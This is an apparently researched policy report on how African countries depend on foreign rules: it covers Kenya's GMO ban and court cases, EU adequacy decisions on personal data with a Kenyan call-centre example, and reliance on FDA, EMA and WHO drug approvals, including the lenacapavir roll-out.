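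Burkina Faso gave up its modified cotton because of fibre quality, not regulation. The country approved Bt cotton in 2008, and by 2014 it covered about 70 per cent of the cotton area. Most farmers harvested more. But the fibres were shorter than those of the local varieties Monsanto had bred the trait into, and the companies that buy the harvest and export the lint said they were losing money on it. They began to withdraw the seed in 2015 and soon returned entirely to conventional cotton. In terms of the decision rule, B was positive for the farmers but negative for the companies, which supplied the seed.

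Weak seed markets would have slowed adoption wherever farmers rarely buy seed. Kenyan farmers get a substantial share of their seed through their own networks, according to *Kenyan farmers granted reprieve in seed-saving dispute* (Farmer's Weekly). *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) summarises the arguments of Kenyan critics of the technology, who say that maize yields are low, even though good hybrids are on sale, because soils are poor and farmers use little fertiliser. A Bt gene protects a harvest from insects but does not improve the soil. A study for the African Development Bank, cited by Elliott and Madan, also found that most African countries' capacity to develop and spread modified crops was "seriously deficient". Their markets are also too small and poor to attract much private investment.

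Cotton is the crop that best supports Paarlberg's argument. Bt cotton suited small farmers, and Elliott and Madan report yield gains of 24 per cent in China and 37 per cent in India, where farmers were already growing it in 2002. European buyers accepted the fibre. Yet Ethiopia, Malawi, Eswatini and Kenya approved Bt cotton only from about 2018 onwards. Missing laws and cautious officials probably account for much of this delay of more than fifteen years, and poor seed supply for some. A lack of suitable traits or a risk to exports cannot explain it.

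By the end of 2024, farmers in eight African countries could legally plant at least one modified crop. Ongu and colleagues listed seven of them in early 2023, and Ghana later became the eighth.

- South Africa: maize, soybeans and cotton
- Nigeria: cowpeas, cotton and, since 2024, maize
- Ghana: cowpeas
- Kenya, Ethiopia, Malawi, Sudan and Eswatini: cotton

### Kenya's ban and its courts

Kenya already had a working biosafety law when it banned modified food. In 2011 and 2012 it approved 28 imports of modified maize and soybeans for humanitarian purposes. On 8 November 2012, the cabinet told the public health minister to prohibit such imports, along with the open growing of modified crops, until experts had reviewed the effects on human health. The government used public health law and bypassed the biosafety procedure. A task force reported in 2014, but the government never published its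 findings, according to the Court of Appeal's account in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025).

A European study probably helped prompt Kenya's ban. Seven weeks earlier, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini had reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. The European Food Safety Authority rejected the study as inadequate in October, a month before the Kenyan cabinet acted, and the journal retracted it in 2013. The cabinet was therefore more cautious than the EU's scientific advisers. Kenya also had little trade with Europe to protect.

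President William Ruto's cabinet lifted Kenya's ban on modified crops in October 2022, during a drought, and opponents filed at least four petitions against the decision. In December the High Court suspended the decision, citing the precautionary principle. The Environment and Land Court dismissed the Law Society of Kenya's petition in October 2023 for lack of evidence that the crops were harmful, Down To Earth reported. In November 2024 the High Court struck out the remaining petitions without having heard the evidence, because it considered the matter already decided.

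The Kenya Peasants League appealed, and on 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal barred the government from taking any further steps to allow imports or carry out the cabinet's decision while the appeal was pending. The judges found the appeal arguable because an earlier High Court judge had treated the petitions as different from the Law Society's. They also noted that the government did not dispute that modified plants would be hard to remove once they had spread, but they did not rule on safety. They thought a delay of "a couple of months" was worthwhile and ordered a hearing in the court's second term of 2025.

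Kenya's ban on importing modified maize was still in force in September 2026, according to Sihlobo (2026), *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*. A separate case concerns Bt maize, which the biosafety regulator approved for sale in 2025, according to Milling MEA's *Kenyan scientists defend voluntary adoption of Bt maize*. Eastleigh Voice's *Court hears final arguments in GMO maize case* reports that Justice Joe Omido of the High Court in Kisumu heard final arguments in June 2026 and asked for written submissions by July before preparing his judgment.

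The petitioners in these cases have argued about health, the environment, public consultation and control over seed, and the Court of Appeal's ruling does not mention sales to Europe. Their campaign does have European links. Greenpeace Africa, part of an organisation headquartered in the Netherlands, celebrated the ruling at a joint press conference with the Peasants League, and the precautionary principle that the judges applied is also central to European policy. Europe influenced the outcome but did not force it, since Kenyan groups brought the cases and Kenyan judges decided them, against a government that wanted the crops.

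### What the delays may have cost

Wesseler and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, treated approval as a choice between approving a crop now and waiting to learn more about a risk that may be irreversible. In their framework, waiting makes sense only if what regulators might learn is worth more than the harvests lost in the meantime. Assuming that farmers adopt a new crop gradually, they estimated that a one-year delay in approving Nigeria's modified cowpea would cost $33 million to $46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The range for deaths is wide because little is known about how many lives better harvests save.

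The Breakthrough Institute's *Genetically Modified Crops in Kenya* estimated what Kenya lost through delays in adopting Bt cotton, Bt maize and a potato that resists late blight. The Standard's *How Kenya's delays on GMO are hurting farmers* gives the total as 20.4 billion shillings between 2019 and 2023, or $157 million at about 130 shillings to the dollar. That is $31 million a year, roughly five times the yearly gain that the older COMESA study expected for Kenya from cotton and maize alone.

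The total probably overstates what the ban and the courts cost. It includes losses from 2019, but the maize was not ready until 2021, and the regulator approved the potato's first confined field trial only in 2022. Some of the loss therefore comes from slow research. Several of the study's partners also had a stake in the result, including the African Agricultural Technology Foundation, a joint applicant for the Bt maize.

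The import ban also has a cost for consumers, which rises in a drought. Sihlobo, citing the US Department of Agriculture, writes that Kenya may have to import 2 million of the 4 million tonnes of maize it needs in 2026–27. Kenyans eat white maize, and South Africa, an obvious supplier, grows mostly modified varieties. Sihlobo is South Africa's presidential envoy on agriculture and chief economist of its agribusiness chamber, so he speaks for the likely sellers. But if Kenya must buy half its maize abroad while refusing a major supplier, its consumers are likely to pay more, whether or not Kenyan farmers ever plant modified seed.

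## European Union adequacy decisions on personal data

Kenya's data commissioner has negotiated with the European Commission about personal data, which in EU law means any information about an identifiable person. Kenyan companies would like to answer calls, process claims and keep accounts for European clients, but their staff would need to see European customers' records, and EU law restricts access to these from abroad. The two sides finished the technical part of their talks in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*. If the formal steps succeed, Kenya will be the first African country whose data protection the EU officially recognises.

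The restriction comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people in the EU the right to see, correct and in some cases erase the data that organisations hold about them. Organisations also need a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use the data. The GDPR lets personal data leave the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein only if it stays protected, because a company could otherwise avoid these duties by moving its records to a country without a privacy law. An older directive had imposed much the same condition since 1998. Data protection is a fundamental right under the EU's Charter, so the Commission can't bargain it away as it might a tariff, and European judges can annul the Commission's decisions.

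The simplest way to meet the condition is an adequacy decision from the Commission, which lets companies send personal data to the country as freely as within the EU. Without one, each company has to arrange its own safeguards or rely on narrow exceptions.

### How a country obtains a decision

A government can ask for an assessment, but the Commission chooses which countries to assess. In 2017 it said it would consider a country's trade with the EU, how much data flows there from Europe, its political relations with the EU, and whether its law could serve as a model for its region. These criteria mostly favour large trading partners, though the last one helps a country like Kenya.

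Officials then compare the country's legal system with the EU's. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the protection must be "essentially equivalent", although the country may achieve it by different means. Under Article 45 of the GDPR, the Commission has to examine:

- the rights that the country's laws give people over their data, and its rules on passing data on to other countries
- whether an independent regulator enforces those laws
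- whether the country respects the rule of law and lets Europeans go to court there if someone misuses their data
- the powers of police, intelligence services and the military to obtain data from companies
- the country's international commitments on data protection

If the result is favourable, the Commission drafts a decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection regulators, gives an opinion. Representatives of the member states then vote on the draft, and the Commission adopts it. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the European Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision at any time, but only on the ground that the decision exceeds the Commission's powers.

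For Brazil, this formal stage took less than five months. The Commission launched it in September 2025, the board then found Brazil's law closely aligned with the GDPR, and the Commission adopted the decision on 26 January 2026 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). Brazil's data protection authority recognised the EU's protection in return the next day. The decision is part of a wider trade partnership between the EU and several Latin American countries, according to Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*.

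The Commission must review each decision at least every four years. In July 2026 it finished its first review of South Korea and found that the country still protected personal data adequately. The decisions on the United Kingdom also had an expiry date. When the United Kingdom changed its data law, the Commission extended them for six months while it studied the changes, then renewed them in December 2025.

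The Court of Justice has struck down two adequacy decisions, both concerning the United States. American law does not cover privacy as broadly as EU law, so in 2000 the Commission recognised a scheme called Safe Harbor, which covered only companies that certified that they followed its privacy principles. The court struck it down in 2015 because it did not sufficiently limit American authorities' access to Europeans' data. About 4,500 companies had joined, and they had four months to find another legal basis for transferring data. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, but the court struck it down in 2020. A third scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, has operated since 2023.

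Seventeen countries, territories and organisations now hold an adequacy decision:

| First decided | Holders |
|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | Switzerland, Canada (commercial organisations), Argentina, Guernsey, Isle of Man |
| 2008–2012 | Jersey, Andorra, Faroe Islands, Israel, Uruguay, New Zealand |
| 2019–2021 | Japan, United Kingdom, South Korea |
| 2023 | United States (certified companies, under the current scheme) |
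| 2025 | European Patent Organisation |
| 2026 | Brazil |

Argentina and Brazil are the only lower-income countries with an EU adequacy decision, and both are middle-income. No African country has one. A decision for Kenya would create the first such partnership between the EU and an African country, according to *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026), by the EU commissioner and the Kenyan data commissioner who led the two sides. The Commission still has to draft its decision and get it through the board and the member states. At Brazil's pace, Kenya could have a decision by the middle of 2027.

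### A call centre in Nairobi

If a Dutch online furniture shop hires a 20-agent call centre in Nairobi, the agents will open customer records containing names, addresses and past orders. European regulators treat viewing these records from Nairobi as a transfer of personal data, even if the records stay on a server in Amsterdam.

The shop could ask every customer to consent to the transfer, but regulators interpret this exception strictly, and it is impractical for thousands of people. Multinational companies can adopt binding corporate rules, which cover transfers within the group once regulators have approved them, but the Nairobi company is an outside contractor. The shop will therefore probably use standard contractual clauses, a contract that the Commission has written and that the parties may not weaken. Surveys cited by Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Trade, Data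 Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions*, show that European companies use these clauses widely. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The shop records which data the agents will see, for what purpose and for how long.
2. The two companies take the version of the clauses meant for a client and its contractor and fill in the annexes, which describe the data, the security measures and any subcontractors.
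3. They assess whether Kenyan law or practice could stop the Nairobi company from keeping its promises, for instance because the intelligence services could demand customers' records. If the risk is serious, they must add protection or give up the transfer. Encryption is little help, since the agents have to read the records.
4. The Nairobi company signs. It has to accept audits by the shop, report data breaches and official demands for records, and let the shop's customers enforce many of the clauses in a European court.
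5. The companies revise the documents when the work changes, for example if the agents start handling payments.

Ferracane and colleagues mention fees for data specialists, consultants and outside auditors but give no prices, so the figures here are assumptions. If the paperwork costs €20,000 to set up and €10,000 a year to maintain, it costs €50,000 over a three-year contract. If the shop pays €10 an hour for each of 20 agents, and each works 1,800 hours a year, the contract is worth €1.08 million. The paperwork costs 4.6 per cent of that, nearly half the profit of a company with a 10 per cent margin. A competitor with 400 agents would earn €21.6 million over the same period, and paperwork costing four times as much would take less than 1 per cent of it.

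An adequacy decision would remove only part of this cost. The shop would no longer need the transfer clauses or the assessment of Kenyan surveillance law, but the GDPR would still require a contract with the Nairobi company, security measures and reports of data breaches. If half the cost disappeared, the 20-agent company would save about 23 cents per hour of work. Kenyan companies would gain this advantage over competing call centres in India, the Philippines and South Africa, which have no adequacy decisions.

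An adequacy decision would save little compared with the difference between Kenyan and Dutch wages, which is the main reason to move the work. It might matter more if some clients' lawyers rule out countries without one, but it is hard to know how many do. In *Kenya Nears EU Data Agreement for Outsourcing Ambitions*, Musoba (2026) presents the arrangement as a boost to the industry.

### Digital trade after an adequacy decision

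Ferracane and colleagues tried to measure the effect with a gravity model, a statistical model in which trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. They used trade data from 1995 to 2018, a period in which the EU made 13 adequacy decisions. Their narrowest definition of digital trade covers electronic goods, software, telecommunications and publishing, and wider ones add business services, finance and other sectors. In simplified form, the model is:

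exports = exp(β × adequacy + other agreements + exporter in that year + importer in that year + country pair)

Adequacy is 1 for trade between the EU and a country that holds a decision, and 0 otherwise. The exporter and importer terms account for anything that affects a country's trade with all its partners in a given year, such as a recession. The pair term accounts for things that don't change, such as distance and a shared language. Each pair also has its own trend over time, in case the EU tends to grant adequacy to countries whose digital trade with it is already growing. The coefficient β shows whether trade rose more after a decision than the other terms would predict.

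With all the controls, digital trade was about 6 per cent higher after an adequacy decision, and the highest estimates reached 14 per cent. Most of the effect came from the United States. Estimated separately, the two American schemes were associated with an increase of about 8 per cent. Estimates for the other decisions ranged from a 4 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise, and none was statistically different from zero.

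The other decisions may still have had an effect. For the narrowest definition of digital trade, the published figures imply a 95 per cent range from about an 8 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise, so a gain as large as the American one is possible. Most of these countries and territories are small, and small trade flows are harder to measure.

Countries with adequacy also traded more with one another. Ferracane and colleagues estimated this "club effect" at 13 per cent, but found it only in connection with the American schemes. One explanation is that American companies that handled European data moved some of their outsourced work to countries that the EU also recognised. About 7 per cent of digital trade, measured by value added, moved to club members from countries without adequacy or from the members' own suppliers, so some of the club's gain may have been a loss for countries like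 Kenya. The club effect is less certain than the direct one, because in the main dataset it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers calculated the margin of error more strictly.

Argentina was the only lower-income country with a decision in the period studied. The researchers compared it with a "synthetic" Argentina, a weighted mix of other Spanish-speaking Latin American countries whose digital trade had followed a similar path before 2003, when Argentina received its decision. Argentina's total digital trade afterwards did no better than the synthetic Argentina's. Its trade with other countries that had adequacy held up while the synthetic Argentina's declined, mainly because of sales to the United States. The comparison is fragile because it uses only a few years of earlier data and the decision came just after Argentina's financial collapse of 2001–02. But it suggests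 that a decision is likely to redirect some of a lower-income country's digital trade rather than greatly increase the total.

### Privacy laws and trade within Africa

A country that wants an adequacy decision usually needs a general privacy law, which affects its trade with every country. *The Brussels effect in Africa*, by Ferracane, González Ugarte and van der Marel, examines how such laws might affect trade in services among 54 African countries. The number of these countries with a comprehensive data protection law rose from 7 in 2010 to 36 in 2023, and most of these laws resemble the GDPR.

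The researchers sorted the countries' rules on sending data abroad into three models. In 2023, 14 countries had an open model, with no restrictions. Another 26 had a conditional model like the EU's, which allows transfers if the destination's data protection is adequate, the person consents or the companies sign suitable contracts. The other 14 had a control model like China's, which requires local processing or government approval for transfers.

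They then asked whether two countries with the same model traded more digital services with each other, relative to other services. Pairs with open rules traded more, pairs with conditional rules traded 6 to 8 per cent less, and pairs with control rules showed no clear difference. Pairs in which both countries had a comprehensive privacy law traded 4 to 6 per cent less. Pairs of low-income countries and pairs of countries at different income levels accounted for much of this reduction. The researchers suggest that firms in poorer countries find it harder to recover the cost of compliance.

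Countries with EU-style data rules don't automatically accept each other's protection. A Ghanaian firm that sends customer data to Kenya may need the same kind of contract clauses as a Dutch shop sending data to a country without an EU adequacy decision. An EU adequacy decision for Ghana or Kenya would not change that.

*The Brussels effect in Africa* (2025) estimates that open data flows across the continent could raise digital services trade between African countries by 10.3 per cent, or about $125 million. The gain is small because African countries buy only about $1.2 billion of digital services from one another each year. It would average $2.3 million for each of the 54 countries.

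The study shows a correlation, and there are several reasons to doubt that privacy laws caused the lower trade.

- Many of the African trade figures are estimates, some of them produced by gravity models. If a statistician predicted the trade between two countries from their size and distance, a new privacy law cannot have affected the figure. The researchers used this database because the alternative had large gaps for Africa, and they urge caution.
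- Governments don't adopt laws at random. A country might pass a privacy law at the same time as it tightens its rules on banking or telecommunications, which could also affect digital services. The researchers used rules from two years earlier to predict trade, which reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.
- Many countries in the open group simply have no rules on data transfers. The results may therefore say little about a country that has a strong privacy law and also lets data leave freely. In an earlier study of 143 economies, that combination went with the most digital services trade.
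- Strict control rules should cost firms more than conditional ones, yet they showed no clear effect. The researchers suggest that governments may not enforce them. If so, governments may not enforce the milder conditional rules much either, and something else could explain the lower trade.

The study also leaves out trade with Europe, where the benefits of an adequacy decision should appear, and it cannot put a value on privacy.

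### Did Europe impose these laws?

The charge of "regulatory imperialism" comes from *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology. ITIF argues that the promise of adequacy pushes countries into adopting costly laws, while the Commission alone decides whether to grant it. Its examples are India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa, which had GDPR-style laws but no adequacy decision. ITIF published the paper on 26 January 2026, the day the Commission adopted its adequacy decision on Brazil.

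ITIF is most convincing on the burden these laws put on poor regulators. Kenya's data protection authority estimated that it lacked 76 per cent of the resources it needed for its 2022–2025 plan. Egypt passed a law in 2020 but still had no authority in 2022. That year, Cape Verde's regulator authorised more than 1,300 transfers of data abroad and fined no one for breaking the law. Its limited staff were largely processing permits for transfers that would probably have happened anyway.

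Other parts of ITIF's argument are weaker. ITIF treats requirements to store data locally as a feature of the GDPR, but the GDPR contains no such requirement. Kenya's Act lets a minister order local processing for strategic reasons, but Kenya did not copy that power from the GDPR. ITIF also cites an estimate that restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's output by 9.1 per cent between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR applied only from May 2018, and the main duties in South Africa's privacy law took effect in 2020. To show what countries without adequacy are missing, ITIF uses Ferracane and colleagues' figure of 14 per cent more digital trade, but it does not mention that the United States accounted for most of the effect.

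India gives a better idea of what countries lose without adequacy. ITIF puts India's trade in digital services with the EU at €20 billion in 2023. Indian companies did this trade without an adequacy decision, presumably by using contractual clauses. The loss, L in the decision rule, is much smaller here than for an exporter whose grain Europe turns away, because trade continues at a higher cost. The GDPR therefore puts less pressure on governments than a ban would.

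Niger, Guinea and Benin have also passed data protection laws, though they have little digital trade to protect. Africa's exports of digital services come mostly from South Africa, Morocco, Ghana, Egypt and Mauritius, according to CIPESA's *Why Data and AI Governance Are Central to Africa’s Digital Trade Ambitions*. The three countries' laws require government approval for transfers of personal data abroad, even when the person has consented. This is stricter than what the EU requires, so the hope of an adequacy decision is unlikely to explain these laws.

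African governments also began writing common privacy rules before the GDPR. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted a data protection act in 2010, and the African Union adopted its Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014. Both came after the EU's 1995 directive and drew on European ideas. Ferracane and colleagues partly link the later wave of African laws to worldwide concern after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013.

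Citizens have also used privacy rights against their own governments, in cases that had little to do with exports to Europe. In India, a challenge to the national identity scheme led the Supreme Court to rule in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, six years before parliament passed its data protection law. In 2021 Kenya's High Court stopped the government's roll-out of a digital identity card because officials had not first done the risk assessment that the country's 2019 Data Protection Act requires.

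The evidence suggests that EU influence, some voluntary imitation and a commercial incentive all contributed to Kenya's data protection law. The EU supported the bill and later presented the law as a model, but Kenyans had their own reasons to want it. The unfairness lies more in the terms on which the EU grants adequacy than in its influence on Kenya. The United States obtained a scheme that binds only the companies that join it, and Japan adopted supplementary rules that apply only to data received from the EU. Kenya's law covers its whole economy, including firms that will never have a European customer, although Kenya might have wanted such a law anyway.

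### The African Continental Free Trade Area's digital protocol

African governments have also agreed on their own rules for data flows. In February 2024 the African Union adopted a digital trade protocol to the African Continental Free Trade Area, the agreement meant to create a single market across the continent. The protocol will enter into force once 22 countries have ratified it.

Ferracane and colleagues analysed a leaked draft from that month. Article 20 requires members to let data, including personal data, cross their borders. Article 21 lets each country choose how to protect privacy. Article 22 stops governments from requiring companies to keep their computers in the country. A government may depart from the rules on data flows and computer location for a legitimate policy objective or to protect essential security interests. The restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily or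 be disguised protectionism, and it may go no further than the objective requires.

The effect depends on how governments interpret these exceptions. The draft left the definition of a legitimate objective to an annex. The obligation will have little force if governments may judge for themselves what is necessary, as in a large Asian trade agreement that the researchers cite. Some existing regional rules also conflict with the obligation, including the ECOWAS act, which restricts transfers to countries outside West Africa. CIPESA, a digital rights group based in Kampala, warns that the protocol may do little for trade if countries lack working systems for governing data.

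Kenya may have difficulty combining the protocol with European adequacy. The Commission considers whether a country's rules protect data sent on to other countries, and a third of African countries still had no comprehensive privacy law in 2023. If Kenya let Europeans' data flow freely to all African countries, it could lose its adequacy decision at the next review. A government that has promised the United States free data transfers in a trade agreement faces a similar problem. Kenya could follow Japan and apply stricter rules only to data from the EU, perhaps using the protocol's exception for legitimate policy objectives. A call centre in Nairobi would then have to keep its European and African records apart. Grain exporters likewise separate modified maize from the rest, but software should make separating records cheaper than keeping separate silos.

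## Relying on foreign drug regulators

The European Commission judges whether Kenya protects personal data well enough for Europeans, while with medicines it is mostly African officials who decide how far to trust American or European regulators' assessments. Regulators call this practice reliance. It lets a small agency use another's scientific work in its own decisions, but the agency keeps the legal responsibility and can still refuse a product. However, international donors pay for many of the medicines in African clinics, and they have their own rules about which regulators' approvals they accept.

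### From first filing to the clinic

A new HIV medicine usually goes through four steps before it reaches a clinic in a country such as Malawi:

1. The manufacturer applies to a regulator with a large scientific staff, usually the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Reviewers there examine the clinical trials and the manufacturing.
2. The manufacturer applies to the World Health Organization (WHO) for prequalification, a check of the product's quality, safety and efficacy and of whether it suits the conditions in which people will use it. WHO began doing this in 1987 to guide the purchase of vaccines by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and added medicines in 2001 in response to the HIV epidemic.
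3. The manufacturer applies to the national regulator in each country, because only that regulator can register the product there.
4. A donor buys the medicine and ships it. For HIV this is often the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, or PEPFAR, the American government's HIV programme.

Makers of generic medicines often start with the regulator at home, in India or China for example, and then go to WHO.

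Donors' purchasing rules push Malawi to rely on FDA and WHO decisions about medicines, although no treaty requires it to. The Global Fund, UNICEF and Gavi, which pays for vaccines, buy only products that WHO has prequalified or that a regulator on WHO's list of trusted authorities has approved (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa*, Center for Global Development, 2026). Malawi may register a locally made malaria tablet without either approval, but its health ministry would then have to pay for the tablet, while the Global Fund supplies an approved one free.

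Governments often waive national registration for products that donors supply, even though their own law requires it. Manufacturers can't get a waiver from the donors' rules as easily, and the market is valuable. *Despite Reforms, WHO 'Prequalification' Program for Vital Medicines and Diagnostics Is Inconsistent* (Santos and Fletcher, 2022) puts the sales of health products that prequalification has made possible in lower-income countries at $3.5 billion.

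### A lag of four to seven years

*Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known measurement of how long products take to be registered in lower-income countries. It covers 205 vaccines and medicines for communicable diseases that WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012, using filing and approval dates from manufacturers, regulators, WHO and buyers. It typically took four to seven years from a product's first application anywhere to its registration in the last of 20 countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

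The team also timed the parts of the process. It called regulators "stringent" if they fully applied the technical standards agreed by the United States, the EU and Japan.

| Part of the process | Time in the 2012 data |
|---|---|
| Prequalification of a medicine that a stringent regulator had approved | median 4 months |
| Prequalification of a vaccine that a stringent regulator had approved | median 16 months, 9 of them waiting for the manufacturer |
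| Prequalification of a generic from an emerging market | median 27 months, 16 of them waiting for the manufacturer |
| National review in Africa after one of these approvals | 1 to 2 years |
| Gap between a new drug's first and last application | median 52 months |
| Gap between a vaccine's first and last application | median 78 months |

These times overlap, so they don't add up to the total. The gaps between applications matter most. If every African regulator had approved a typical new drug on the day it received the application, the last country would still have waited more than four years, because the manufacturer took that long to apply there.

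Companies had several reasons to put off applying. Most of the countries offered little profit, and each required a different set of documents and sent its own questions. Many regulators also required a certificate proving that a rich country had registered the product, and the certificate often arrived late.

Once an application arrived, African regulators often repeated others' work by reviewing the same data, testing samples and inspecting the same factories. WHO teams that interviewed regulators in 26 African countries found a severe lack of qualified staff. WHO also repeated work during prequalification, inspecting vaccine factories even when a stringent regulator already had. It skipped these inspections for medicines, which largely explains why prequalification took 4 months for them and 16 for vaccines.

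Measuring the lag to the last of 20 countries overstates the delay a typical patient faced. But the sample includes only products that WHO eventually prequalified and that donors or UN agencies supplied, so it leaves out medicines that no company ever brought to the region.

Some of the delay had domestic causes that foreign approvals could not fix. In South Africa, much of it came from how the old regulator organised its work. The median time to a decision on a generic medicine was 1,470 days under the process used from 2011 to 2017, according to *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa*. A new regulator cut this to 501 days while clearing the backlog, and to 68 days in a pilot of a redesigned review.

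### The collaborative procedure

Since 2013 WHO has offered regulators a way to avoid repeating each other's reviews. According to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*, the manufacturer agrees that WHO may share its confidential reports, and submits to the national regulator the same file that WHO approved. WHO then gives named officials at that regulator access to its assessment, inspection and test results through a secure website. The regulator promises to decide within 90 days of seeing them. It still charges its usual fees, applies its own law and may reject the product. A parallel version covers products that a stringent regulator has approved, including ones outside WHO's prequalification list.

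Half of the first 215 registrations, up to May 2017, took 79 days or less, counting both the manufacturer's and the regulator's time (WHO 2017). The yearly medians stayed between 73 and 93 days. This is a large improvement on national reviews, which had been taking one to two years. Part of it may reflect selection, since manufacturers choose which products to enter and regulators volunteer to take part.

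Registering all 205 products from the 2016 study in 20 countries would take 4,100 registrations. By 2018 the procedure had produced only 403, according to Blaschke, Lumpkin and Hartman (2019), in *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*. The three, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, report that a good product could by then get through the system in half the time it needed in 2012, though this was a possible time and not the usual one.

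The procedure also can't help a country where nobody has applied. The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly countries can approve a product when that obstacle is removed too. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, supplied many countries at once, and WHO passed its data to regulators that had received no application from the manufacturer. *Strengthening Vaccine Regulation* (2025) examined the approvals of 194 national regulators. Of the 145 countries and territories seeking the AstraZeneca vaccine through COVAX, 101 cleared it within 15 days of WHO's emergency listing, and 28 of those required only an import permit. Richer countries and those with stronger regulators tended to take longer, mainly because they did the original assessments. However, the emergency made officials hurry, and few medicines have a global buyer before any country has registered them.

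### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, developed by the American company Gilead, is an injection that prevents HIV infection when given twice a year. It went through the four steps faster than almost any earlier medicine.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gilead applies in South Africa |
| June 2025 | The FDA approves lenacapavir for prevention |
| July 2025 | The EMA issues a favourable opinion for countries outside the EU |
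| 6 October 2025 | WHO prequalifies it |
| 21 October 2025 | South Africa approves it |
| 4 November 2025 | Zambia approves it, and Zimbabwe follows soon afterwards |
| 1 December 2025 | Zambia and Eswatini begin giving it to patients |
| January 2026 | Kenya approves it |

Zambia's regulator approved lenacapavir in 12 working days and Zimbabwe's in 18, according to allAfrica's *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time* (2025). Both used the collaborative procedure and relied on the EMA's opinion. The EMA had issued that opinion under EU-Medicines for all, a scheme in which it assesses products for use outside the EU and invites regulators from the countries concerned to take part. Experts from Zambia, Zimbabwe, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda had joined the assessment, so their agencies were already familiar with the file.

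WHO based its prequalification of lenacapavir on the same opinion and needed only 36 days, including Gilead's time (WHO, *First lenacapavirs prequalified*, 2025). South Africa's regulator reviewed the drug alongside the EMA and finished in about seven months (SAHPRA, 2025).

Eswatini never registered lenacapavir, but its health ministry authorised the import because a stringent regulator had approved the drug and WHO had prequalified it, according to the University of Liverpool. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, which helps governments introduce new medicines, reports in *From Market Preparation to Accelerated Impact* (2026) that Nigeria's regulator waived registration for the first shipment, which arrived in March 2026.

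Less than five months passed between the American approval and the Zambian one. That isn't directly comparable with the four to seven years in the 2016 study, which measured the time until the last of 20 countries approved a drug. In July 2026 the advocacy group AVAC counted 18 approvals worldwide and 7 pending. AVAC's *Lenacapavir Regulatory Approvals* (2026) lists 15 African countries, including those still deciding and two that use import licences. More than thirty others in sub-Saharan Africa are not listed, perhaps because Gilead has not applied there. Late applications, which caused most of the earlier delay, may be happening again, even for a drug with unusual political backing and donors ready to buy it.

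Supply had become a bigger limit on the use of lenacapavir than registration. South Africa approved the drug before any other African country but launched it in June 2026, six months after Zambia. Its health department had trained more than 1,800 staff and was waiting for shipments. By 7 September it had started 55,123 people on the injection, according to allAfrica's *Over 55,000 People Initiated On Groundbreaking Lenacapavir* (2026). Zambia's first delivery was 500 doses, which ran out by the middle of January. Donors had delivered 191,620 doses to the first nine African countries, about 14 per cent of the plan for 2026, when aidsmap published *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges*.

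Cheaper generics should ease the shortage, and they also go through the FDA. In autumn 2026 the agency gave tentative approval to a version from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's. Tentative approval means a product meets the FDA's standards but can't yet be sold in the United States, usually because of patents. allAfrica's *Generic HIV Prevention Injection Moves Closer to 120 Countries After FDA Approval* (2026) reports that the manufacturer expects to serve 120 lower-income countries at a price close to that of daily preventive pills, with the first supplies due by the end of the year. Although the medicine is mainly for Africans, Dr. Reddy's sought American approval because donors accept it. The FDA had granted 258 full or tentative approvals for HIV medicines by August 2024, but it has no such scheme for generics against other diseases.

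### From "stringent" to "WHO-listed"

A regulator used to count as stringent mainly because of the group it belonged to. Members and observers of the international body that wrote the common technical standards qualified, as did some closely associated countries. Regulators elsewhere could not qualify, however good they were.

WHO has been replacing this with a test of performance. In 2018 it began grading regulators on a scale from 1 to 4, where level 3 means a stable system that does all the main jobs well enough, from reviewing applications to monitoring products on sale. In 2021 it added a higher category, the WHO-listed authority, for regulators that also pass a detailed evaluation of how they work in practice.

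The makeup of the list has hardly changed. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo counted 39 listed authorities, all from high-income countries. By October 2025, 19 regulators worldwide had reached level 3 or 4, nine of them African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

The label now affects how fast a company can get a product prequalified. WHO's *PQT/MED reliance on the work of national regulatory agencies* (2025), a guidance note dated 1 June, describes two routes for medicines:

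- For a product approved by a WHO-listed authority, WHO reads that authority's full reports instead of doing its own review, and aims to decide or respond within 60 days. The manufacturer doesn't normally have to send the complete file.
- For a product approved by a regulator at level 3 or 4, the manufacturer sends the complete file along with the regulator's reports. WHO may rely on some or all of the regulator's work, and aims to respond within 120 days. This route is a pilot.

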